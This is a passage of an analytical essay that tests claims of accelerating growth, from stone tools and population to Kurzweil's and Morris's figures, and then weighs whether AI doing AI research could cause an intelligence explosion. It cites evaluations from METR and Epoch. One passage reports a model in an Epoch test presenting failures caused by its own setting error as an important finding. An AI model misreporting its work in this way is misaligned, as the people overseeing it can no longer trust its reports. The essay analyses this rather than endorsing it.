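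Around 1693, the data shift from this curve to one with feedback four times as strong, which reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. The dates don't fit his explanation well, because, as Garfinkel notes, coal mattered little to global growth before the nineteenth century. Garfinkel credits much of the earlier surge to wider trade and to American crops such as potatoes and corn.

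Yakovenko's forecast is even less convincing. To avoid predicting an infinite population, he makes the curve peak symmetrically at 8.23 billion in 2030, but world population had already passed that number by October 2026. His curve then falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average net loss of 75 million people a year. That is more than the number who now die each year, so the population would at first fall more slowly than he predicts even if nobody had another child.

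His account of the early millennia also has a direct rival in Nielsen (2015). *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* describes three episodes of hyperbolic growth, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE, and from 1400 to 1950. Nielsen denies that there was ever a takeoff from stagnation.

Whether early farmers' numbers appear to have grown exponentially or hyperbolically depends on which guess one uses for the world's population in 5000 BCE. Kremer puts it at 5 million, while Yakovenko's curve, fitted to a Dutch database of reconstructed populations, gives about 23 million. On Kremer's figures, growth averaged 0.004% a year in the five millennia before that date and 0.07% in the five after it, a sixteenfold acceleration. On Yakovenko's curve, the averages are 0.037% and 0.043%. The question can't be settled without a more reliable population figure for 5000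 BCE.

### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools survive much better than evidence of population, so archaeologists can at least examine the tools directly. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, broke toolmaking methods from the whole record into steps and counted the steps. They were looking for cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned until people have techniques that nobody could invent alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* compares this process to a ratchet.

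To see how complex tools can get without cumulative culture, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault looked at tools made by apes, by inexperienced people and by random flaking. These usually took one to six steps to make. The oldest tools, from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, took two to four, according to Scientific American. Toolmakers then used four to seven steps until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). For the first four-fifths of the record, then, toolmakers did little that a beginner couldn't work out alone. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* supports this view of the earliest tools, though other researchers think cumulative culture began with the first of them.

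The increase after 600,000 years ago is good evidence that toolmaking changed faster than before. It is weaker evidence for a smooth curve, because data from only three broad periods could also fit a single jump. The upper limit also depends on how many tools archaeologists have found. A larger sample is more likely to include a rare 18-step method, even if typical methods are the same. The lower limit rose only from four steps to five, so people kept using simple methods alongside the complex ones.

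The main toolmaking traditions don't show steady acceleration either. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), a review, dates their beginnings in Africa to about 2.9 million years ago for the Oldowan, in which people struck simple flakes from a stone, 1.76 million for the Acheulean, known for its hand-axes, and roughly 300,000 for the Middle Stone Age. The Acheulean therefore began about 1.1 million years after the Oldowan, and the Middle Stone Age began after a longer gap of nearly 1.5 million years. However, the review also lists inventions within the Acheulean, including bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, definite use of fire by 780,000 and wooden spears by 400,000.

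That list may be misleading, because wood rots. Key thinks it reasonable to infer from the shoulder anatomy of *Homo erectus* that wooden spears are much older than any that survive. He also estimates statistically that human ancestors began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest find. When the earliest examples of a technology are missing, the technology seems to appear later and more suddenly than it did.

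The toolmakers also changed, which raises a different problem for a single law. Up to 15 species of human ancestors and relatives lived during the Oldowan. Key describes a possible loop in which better tools improved the diet, a better diet fed larger brains, and larger brains led to better tools. Such a loop could have accelerated technology, although he presents parts of it as conjecture. But it would have worked by natural selection over thousands of generations. Inventors today improve technology without any change in their brains, so a smooth curve through both periods would have two different causes.

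It is also unclear what a count of steps measures. In *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, Acheulean toolmaking had more levels of steps within steps than Oldowan toolmaking but fewer rules per sequence, so the two measures rank them in opposite order. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of a site in Israel, warns that some differences between sites may arise because research groups classify stone cores differently. *Complexity and technological evolution*, which looks at technology more broadly, finds no data set adequate to test the common belief that technology grows more complex over time.

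### Did Tasmania lose tools because it had too few people?

Kremer treated Tasmania's simple toolkit as evidence that small populations invent less. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich went further in 2004 and argued that a small population can lose skills it already has. In his model, everyone in the younger generation copies the most skilled older person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and do better, and a larger group has more lucky learners. The average skill changes in each generation by

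−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much the learners' results vary. Skill holds steady when

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Maintaining the skill takes about 600 people if α is seven times β, and about 12,000 if α is ten times β. The densities in Kremer's article imply between 1,200 and 5,000 people on Tasmania, so on this model the Tasmanians could have kept the easier skill but would have lost the harder one after the sea cut them off.

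Even if Henrich is right, the effect of population in his model is weaker than Kremer's argument needs. In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the rate of progress. Henrich's model uses the logarithm of N, so going from one million people to two million helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Vaesen and colleagues dispute Henrich's account of Tasmania. The only tools the islanders are known to have given up are bone points, around 4,000 years ago, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which took more skill. If a shortage of good teachers had destroyed their techniques, the canoes should have disappeared before the bone points. This seems a strong objection to Henrich, although it doesn't explain why Tasmanians stopped making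 the points.

The model's assumptions are also open to question. In small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, and when Krist Vaesen and his coauthors simulated that kind of learning, population size made no difference to skill. Copying the most common behavior doesn't produce an effect of population size either. Four years earlier, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen 2012) had concluded that Henrich's model largely held up when its assumptions were changed, but that a later model by Powell and colleagues, meant to explain the Upper Paleolithic, did not.

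The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence, such as the risk of running out of food. Population size mattered in only two, one on fisher-farmers in Oceania and the other on small food-producing societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a result of the second kind. Across 40 societies, population accounts for 27% of the variation in the number of types of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. Since both positive results come from people who produced food, they are weak evidence that the loop operated among earlier foragers.

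Experiments don't settle whether larger populations develop technology faster. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who could copy one earlier paper plane improved the design over the generations, while people who could copy two or four did not, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Other experimenters have found that larger groups are better at preserving a complex technique. All of these groups were small, so the results may not apply to populations of thousands.

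Contact between groups may matter more than their size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulates the last 120,000 years and finds that scattered bands could keep complex skills through hard times if they adopted practices from distant bands at least as fast as they lost their own. This would help explain how sparse populations kept elaborate toolkits. It would also mean that the total number of foragers in the world is the wrong input for a growth equation, even if we knew it exactly.

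### How far back acceleration goes

Despite all these doubts, Paleolithic foragers' numbers must have grown far more slowly, on average, than those of early farmers. On Kremer's figures, the population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. Projecting that rate backward from his four million people in 10,000 BCE gives a single person about 40,000 years earlier, but by then people had already been living in Africa and Asia for a very long time. Even if the four million is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only about 6,000 years.

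An average growth rate doesn't show whether growth accelerated among foragers. Kremer gives only four population estimates for the 990,000 years before farming: 125,000 people a million years ago, one million in 300,000 BCE, 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE and four million in 10,000 BCE. The growth rate between them rises from 0.0003% a year to 0.0004% and then 0.0012%. If the third estimate were 14% higher, at 3.8 million, the last rate would be lower than the one before it. No method of estimating Paleolithic populations is nearly that accurate. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future (2017)* nevertheless describes growth over the past two million years as hyperbolic and remarkably stable, with only a few interruptions.

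Hanson's steady exponential for the foraging era is equally untestable. Doubling every 224,000 years means that a population of one million gains about three people a year, and one drought or epidemic could wipe out the gains of centuries. Christiano concedes that if growth before farming was zero, not just slow, this would be a serious problem for the theory of continuous acceleration. To distinguish zero growth from a gain of three people a year, we would need a reliable headcount from hundreds of thousands of years ago.

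## What is growing, how fast, and whether that is good

Even perfect population counts going back to the Stone Age would show only how fast the population grew. Adams wrote about coal power, Roodman projects economic output, and Kurzweil's law is about order. Critics ask which of these quantities matters, how fast it is growing, and why more of it would be good.

### What a claim of acceleration has to specify

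Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, asked the contributors to a collection of essays, "What, if anything, can be said to be accelerating?" They had noticed that writers disagreed about the causes, the date and even the nature of a singularity. They settled on two conditions for a singularity hypothesis, which are that growth in some quantity accelerates and that a discontinuity in history follows. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, turned these conditions into three requirements. Anyone who predicts a singularity has to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history.

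A claim can meet some of these requirements and fail others. World population is a clearly defined quantity, and its growth did accelerate, but Thorstad points out that the acceleration ended without a break in history.

"Accelerate" is also ambiguous, because growth can be measured in absolute or relative terms. Going from 1 to 2 is the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3, but the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms and is steady in relative terms. It can also be so slow that few people would call it an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

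Intelligence also has no natural scale. In the usual chess rating system, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is more correct. Thorstad therefore asks what "intelligence" could mean in the claim that AI's intelligence has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years. Doubling every two years for fifty years gives that number, so the figure seems to come from treating intelligence as proportional to hardware.

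### Five candidates

Here are the quantities that come up most often:

| Quantity | How far back the figures go | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No figures, for lack of a common unit | Unknown |
| Paradigm shifts | The first life, but every list gives a different count | Depends on the list |
| Computation per dollar | About 1900 | Doubling every year by 2001 |
| World population | A million years, mostly guesswork | About 1% a year, half the 1968 peak |
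| Gross world product | 10,000 BCE or earlier, mostly guesswork | 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019 |

Computation per dollar is well measured, but only for the industrial age. Estimates of population and economic output go back much further, but these are the wrong quantities for predicting what machines can do. Anyone who draws a curve from stone tools to the price of computing switches quantities partway, and needs a reason to think that growth in one implies growth in the other.

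The twentieth century gives little reason to think that growth in computing power brings comparable growth in the economy. By Kurzweil's formula, computation per dollar doubled about 48 times between 1900 and 2000. In Hanson's data, world output doubled about five times and population about twice. A firm that spends 2% of its budget on calculation saves at most 2% when calculation becomes free, unless it finds new uses for calculation.

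Population and output grew together while incomes stayed near subsistence, but that link broke when richer parents began having fewer children. Faster computers don't guarantee more order, because doubling the speed of a useless program doesn't make it useful.

### Kurzweil's years of progress

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of technological progress was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at "today's rate", compared with about 25 years' worth in the twentieth.

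To check this, let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. After t years, the rate is 2^(t/10). Adding it up over T years gives

progress = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1) ≈ 14.43 × (2^(T/10) − 1)

For a full century, the term in brackets is 1,023 and the total is about 14,800 years. The same calculation run backward gives 14.4 years for the twentieth century. Both of his figures are therefore too high, as is his prediction of a hundred years of progress in the first 25 years of the new century.

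| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Smooth doubling | Each decade counted at its final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| 2000 to 2100 | 20,000 | 14,800 | 20,460 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 25 | 14.4 | 20 |

Judging by the last column, he probably treated each decade as if its final rate of progress had applied throughout. This reproduces his figures for the future, but not the 25 for the past.

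Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is itself increasing. This could in principle explain the difference, but no steady rise in the percentage growth rate of progress gives both of his numbers. If the growth rate rises by 0.11% a year, the twenty-first century contains 20,000 years of progress, but the twentieth contains only 14.6. For the twentieth century to contain 25, the growth rate has to rise by about 3% a year, and the twenty-first century then contains about a billion billion.

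These errors don't much affect his forecast. He says the twenty-first century will see almost a thousand times as much change as the twentieth, and doubling every decade gives a ratio of 1,024. A bigger problem is that this doubling doesn't fit his own account of the past, in which a paradigm shift took a century or two around 1000 CE and a few years by 2001. If "a few" means four, doubling every decade implies that a paradigm shift in 1900 took about 4,000 years. Going from 150 years to four takes about five doublings, so at one per decade the whole speed-up since the Middle Ages would have happened after about 1950. All progress before 1900, from stone tools to railways, would equal about five days of progress at the 2000 rate.

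According to a summary of a talk he gave in 2005, Kurzweil used a different measure and said that the next hundred years would bring as much change as the last 20,000. That is a far weaker claim, because if the rate of progress doubles every decade, all progress before 2000 equals 14.4 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and the world would have matched it by 2010.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess tries to show that such growth is absurd. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's progress would have taken twenty years at the 2000 rate, and that people would make as much progress again in 14 years and then in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval, and by the fifteenth round a century's worth of change takes about eight hours. But if the intervals keep halving, growth is hyperbolic and would reach infinity after 28 years. If the rate instead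 doubles every decade, the first three intervals are 12.6, 6.6 and 4.5 years, and the fifteenth is about eleven months. A century's worth of change in eleven months would still be extraordinary, but it isn't obviously impossible.

"A year of progress" is a figure of speech until someone supplies a unit of progress, and without a unit nobody can check any of these figures. Computation per dollar doesn't work as the unit, because neither way of counting it gives a doubling every decade. It was doubling every year in 2001, so the rate of progress doubles every year if we count the computation added per dollar and stays constant if we count the doublings. Counting paradigm shifts brings back the problem of who makes the list.

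### Morris's index

In *Social Development* (2010), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris scores societies since the end of the last Ice Age on their ability to get things done, which he calls social development. He compares the most developed region of the East with that of the West on four traits: energy use per person, organization (measured by the size of the largest city), capacity for war, and information technology. On each trait, the highest-scoring society in 2000 gets 250 points and the others get points in proportion. Americans in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories a day each, counting food, fuel and materials, so foragers who used 4,000 get 4.36 points.

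Information technology involves more guesswork. Morris estimates how many adults could read and calculate, and at what level, then multiplies by a number for the technology they had. This multiplier is 2.5 for the United States in 2000, 0.05 for the West in 1900, and 0.01 for all earlier periods. The fiftyfold rise during the twentieth century is his impression from the literature. He considered using Moore's law but rejected it because, working back from 2000, the Western score would shrink to the smallest measurable amount before even reaching 1970. He thought it ridiculous to treat the technology of the first moon landing as too primitive to measure.

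He gives societies without writing or number symbols a score of zero because he knows no way to compare how well they handled information. The index therefore can't show whether information processing accelerated before about 3300 BCE, when the first nonzero Western score appears.

These are his scores for the West at five dates:

| | Energy | Largest city | War | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
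| 14,000 BCE | 4.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 100 CE | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |

The economic historian Eric Jones observed in a review that energy contributes most to the combined score. Another reviewer, on the blog Bayesian Investor, objected that information and military power hardly matter until about 1900 and then rise so fast that they will probably soon be all that matters. Each is right about a different period, since war and information account for 8 of the West's 170 points in 1900 and 500 of its 906 in 2000.

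They also account for the recent acceleration. The total grew 3.4-fold in the nineteenth century and 5.3-fold in the twentieth, but energy use per person grew at nearly the same rate in both centuries (2.4-fold and then 2.5-fold), and the growth of the largest city slowed.

Even the 5.3 depends on the base year. Morris weights the traits equally at their 2000 levels because he sees no reason to favor any of them. If he had used their 1900 levels instead, the Western total would have grown about 33-fold over the same century. Statisticians face this problem whenever they combine quantities that grow at different speeds, and historical evidence can't settle which base year is right.

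The scores also fall over longer periods. The West's total dropped by a third between 100 and 700 CE and didn't return to its Roman level until the eighteenth century.

In a talk about his later book, *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), Morris projected the twentieth century's rates of change forward and found that the East would overtake the West in 2103, at about 5,000 points. The method is neither linear nor conservative, though he described it as both. If each region gained as many points every century as it did in the twentieth, the West would have about 1,640 in 2100 and the East would never catch up. The West gets close to 5,000 only if its total score compounds at its twentieth-century rate. If each trait compounded at its own twentieth-century rate, the Western total in 2100 would be about 33,000, with 97% of it from war and information.

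Morris infers that the twenty-first century could bring four times as much change as all the time since the Ice Age. That is true if change is measured in points, but if it is measured in doublings, the century would bring about a third as much, because the Western score has doubled 7.7 times since 14,000 BCE and would need another 2.5 doublings to reach 5,000.

An audience member asked Morris whether information technology might let people spread out, so that a huge city would become a sign of poor organization. He agreed that it could, and added that such indexes might look like a joke in twenty or thirty years. His projection implied cities of 140 million people by 2100, which he found very hard to imagine.

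The index is better suited to the purpose Morris designed it for, comparing East and West at the same date. He calculates that the broad pattern of which side led when would hold even if he had scored one side 10% too high throughout and the other 10% too low. He doesn't test how such errors, or different weights, would affect a forecast for 2100.

### More evolved and better

Morris's index of development gives a quarter of its points for the ability to wage war, so it can't also measure how well people live, and he doesn't claim that it does. He says that modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan, but that this doesn't imply its people are worthier or happier. When he predicts a richer and safer future, he relies on other evidence, such as his estimate that people today are about a tenth as likely to die violently as they would have been in a Stone Age society.

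Other writers have treated growth itself as progress. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in 1857 that everything from stars to languages develops from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. He called this progress and deliberately left human happiness out of the definition. Later he argued that more evolved conduct is also better. Kurzweil similarly calls evolving the purpose of life. But he defines order as information that fits a purpose, so order is only as good as the purpose it fits. For example, a formula for a deadlier nerve gas has more order than a formula for a weaker one.

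The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued against using evolution as a moral guide in an 1893 lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He noted that "fittest" only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought that societies improve morally by resisting the struggle for existence, for instance by helping people who would otherwise die. Huxley agreed that sympathy had evolved too, but he said the impulses of thieves and murderers have just as natural an origin, so knowing where an impulse came from doesn't tell anyone whether to follow it.

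The philosopher G. E. Moore generalized the point in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that "good" doesn't mean "more evolved". If it did, asking whether a more evolved society is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but people can sensibly ask the question and disagree about the answer.

A well-known reply to Moore is that "water" and "H2O" don't mean the same either, and people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O. Water still turned out to be H2O, and goodness might in principle turn out to be order in the same way. But chemists had experiments to support their claim, and an example like the nerve gas is evidence against the claim that goodness is order.

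Spencer had a better defense because he gave a reason for valuing evolution other than evolution itself. He held that more life is good because life brings more pleasure than pain. But on that view growth is good only when it makes lives go well, and whether it does is a question of fact.

Bess doubts that anyone can assume technological growth will turn out well. He complains that Kurzweil's story of the universe lacks a sense of the tragic, and recalls how close Kennedy and Khrushchev came to nuclear war in 1962. He thinks people probably have no fixed destiny, and that the same growing powers could serve or destroy them.

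### The health of early farmers

The start of farming shows that well-being can fall while population and energy use grow. Kremer estimates that world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1. Morris estimates that daily energy use in the Western core rose from 5,000 to 8,000 kilocalories per person between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Yet in many regions the skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of the foragers before them and show more tooth decay and more signs of anemia and infection. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were nearly four centimeters shorter than predicted.

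Farmers ate fewer kinds of food and lived close to their animals and their own waste. Their numbers probably grew anyway because settled women had children at shorter intervals, and the extra births outnumbered the extra deaths. Once the population had grown, people couldn't easily return to foraging, since the same land would have fed far fewer of them that way.

The skeletons may exaggerate the decline. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that disease takes time to mark a bone, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. Morris rejects the economic historian Gregory Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BCE. He says social scientists who reach such conclusions look only at food. Foragers used perhaps 2,000 kilocalories a day on things other than food, while people in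 Roman Italy may have used 25,000 on houses, clothes, fuel and tools. These were real benefits, but they don't make up for anemia, and the average doesn't show how much of this energy went to slaves.

Someone could also count the additional lives as a gain. Suppose a forager's life contains 10 units of well-being and a farmer's contains 6. With Kremer's figures, total well-being rises from 40 million units to about a billion, although the average falls by 40%. People who care about the total will call this an improvement if the farmers' lives were worth living, but people who care about the average will call it a loss, and we can't settle that disagreement with population figures.

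The best reply is that farming eventually fed the cities, scholars and engineers that made modern medicine possible. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. That is an improvement whether or not progress is defined as growth. But it took about ten thousand years, and the people who lived shorter or sicker lives in the meantime did not benefit. More children survive now because of vaccines, clean water and better food, so anyone who expects more information processing to be good for people has to explain which of its uses would help them as much, and who would benefit.

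## Whether AI that does research supplies the mechanism

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", Good wrote in a passage that Thorstad quotes. This argument for superhuman machines doesn't depend on a historical growth curve, and it would be just as strong if technology had improved at a steady pace since the Stone Age.

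"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a better machine may be only slightly better. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in three premises:

1. There will be machines as intelligent as people.
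2. If there are, there will be machines more intelligent than any person.
3. If there are, there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers adds the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines, gets in the way. For the last premise, he assumes that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises in proportion. This fills the gap in Good's argument. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as good as the first machine.

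Chalmers's evidence is that a fairly small difference in intelligence let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, whereas the argument depends on the proportion holding through many generations of machines. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. These replies seem to show that Chalmers hasn't established that the proportion will hold, but not that it will fail.

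### The condition for runaway growth

Each improvement in AI has two opposite effects on the next one. It gives the machines more research ability, which speeds up discovery, and it uses up one of the easier discoveries, which slows it down. Let y be the research ability of the AI systems that run on a fixed stock of chips. If research output rises as y^λ and the difficulty of further progress rises as y^β, then

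g = s × y^λ / y^β = s × y^(λ − β)

This is the general growth equation again, with a feedback exponent B of λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is larger than β.

It is easier to see with doublings. Suppose that AI does all the research, that twice the ability means twice the research (λ = 1), and that the first doubling takes 12 months. How long the later ones take depends on how much harder each doubling makes the next:

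| Each doubling makes the next harder by a factor of | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 2.5 | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | 33 years |

Discovery gets harder in every row. In the top row, each doubling takes 50% more research than the one before, but twice as much research is being done, so the doublings speed up and the formula reaches infinity after four years. In the bottom row, the machines also keep improving themselves. Their progress is fast but slows down, and after four years they are about eight times as good as at the start.

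The factor may change over time. If it starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 with each doubling, growth accelerates for about four years, during which the machines become 128 times as good, and then begins to slow. So an intelligence explosion could happen and still be limited, and we can't tell from an estimate of today's factor where it would end.

### How much harder discovery has become

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort, in several industries and in the American economy. Chip makers needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. Across the whole economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double that often to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

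These are historical figures about human researchers, and people often cite them as if they ruled out an explosion. It helps to convert them into the factors in the table. Moore's law gave about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, and

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

so each doubling made the next only 14% harder. If chips had designed their own successors, and if twice the transistors had done twice the research, growth would have run away easily. The whole economy looks very different. With income per person doubling every 35 years, each doubling made the next about 6.5 times as hard, which is far on the other side of the line.

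Nobody has a good measurement for AI software. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 doublings of software quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In terms of the table, each doubling of quality would make the next between 1.2 and 5.7 times as hard. Their middle value of 1.2 doublings gives a factor of about 1.8, which is slightly on the runaway side, but the range includes nearly everything from the chip industry to the whole economy.

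The result of Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* depends heavily on what one measures. In the model, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom assumes that capacity doubled every 18 months with constant effort, and gets a feedback exponent of 1. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

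Thorstad objects that research effort wasn't constant, since Bloom and colleagues found that it rose 18-fold. He is right, but if we measure capacity in transistors, accounting for this rise lowers the exponent only to about 0.8, and growth still becomes infinite. His case against an explosion therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

### Thorstad's objections

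His evidence for that claim is that exponential increases in computing brought roughly linear gains in performance across chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. If research ability behaves similarly, λ is small, and even a difficulty factor of 1.14 might be enough to slow growth. But a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another, as with chess ratings. The argument depends on how much more research a better system does, which can't be measured with chess programs because they do no research.

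Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch are caught first and later ones take more effort. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. He argues that machines can't escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. But his objection concerns how much each researcher discovers, and an intelligence explosion would also add many more researchers, which would increase the total.

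Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research the slow part may be experiments, which take time on expensive chips no matter who designed them. How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments:

- Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally and can partly replace each other, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Ten times as much thinking then gives 3.2 times the progress, and there is no upper limit.
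- Suppose instead that experiments take up half the time and nobody can do with fewer or faster ones. Thinking ten times as fast then gives 1.8 times the progress, and no amount of thinking will ever give more than twice.

Economists use both kinds of model. A careful researcher can partly make up for having little computing power by choosing experiments better and running small ones first, so the strict version is probably too pessimistic for moderate speed-ups. It becomes more plausible as thinking gets a hundred or a thousand times as fast, because at some point the researcher has nothing left to plan until a result comes back.

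Thorstad's last objection is that physics limits growth. Transistors are only about ten atoms across, new chip factories cost billions, and chips overheat if too much energy goes through them. There must be a limit, but we can't tell much from these facts about where it is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one advanced AI chip uses hundreds. So physics allows much more efficient thinking than today's hardware does, and better software can improve results on existing chips.

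Thorstad concludes that people who predict an explosion carry the burden of proof. That was reasonable in 2024, when he had to judge mostly from other technologies. Since then, researchers have started to measure how well AI does AI research.

### Long tasks and good judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

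How useful a 50% success rate is depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If a program can recognize a correct solution, a model has a 99.9% chance of finding one in ten independent attempts. But if a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody can tell when one has gone wrong, the chance of getting the whole project right is about one in a thousand. Much of programming is like the first case, and choosing what to study is more like the second.

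METR therefore included tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Based on what it had seen by September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

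The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that staff would have rejected or revised every submission. One model set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing, a mistake that a good intern would probably have avoided.

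A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would hinder machines meant to improve themselves.

The test closest to Good's argument requires a model to invent a better way of training models. In October, Owen and Bye (2026) described such a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They took a recent technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes, and asked other models that had never seen the paper describing it to find something as good. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered one technique, so it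 gives only a rough idea of how much of this work models can do, but they could do some of it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Machines can speed up research long before they can do all of it. METR (2026) made this point in a May review that criticized Anthropic for overlooking it. But the speed-up is hard to measure, and each available method has an obvious weakness.

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so changing the model made the work about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment had no group working without AI, and it tested a single task with an easily measured result.

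Another way to estimate research output is to count code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If code and other work contribute equally, and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried several standard models, and all of them gave more than a doubling. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before. If the machines write longer programs for the same purpose, the factor of eight is too high. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

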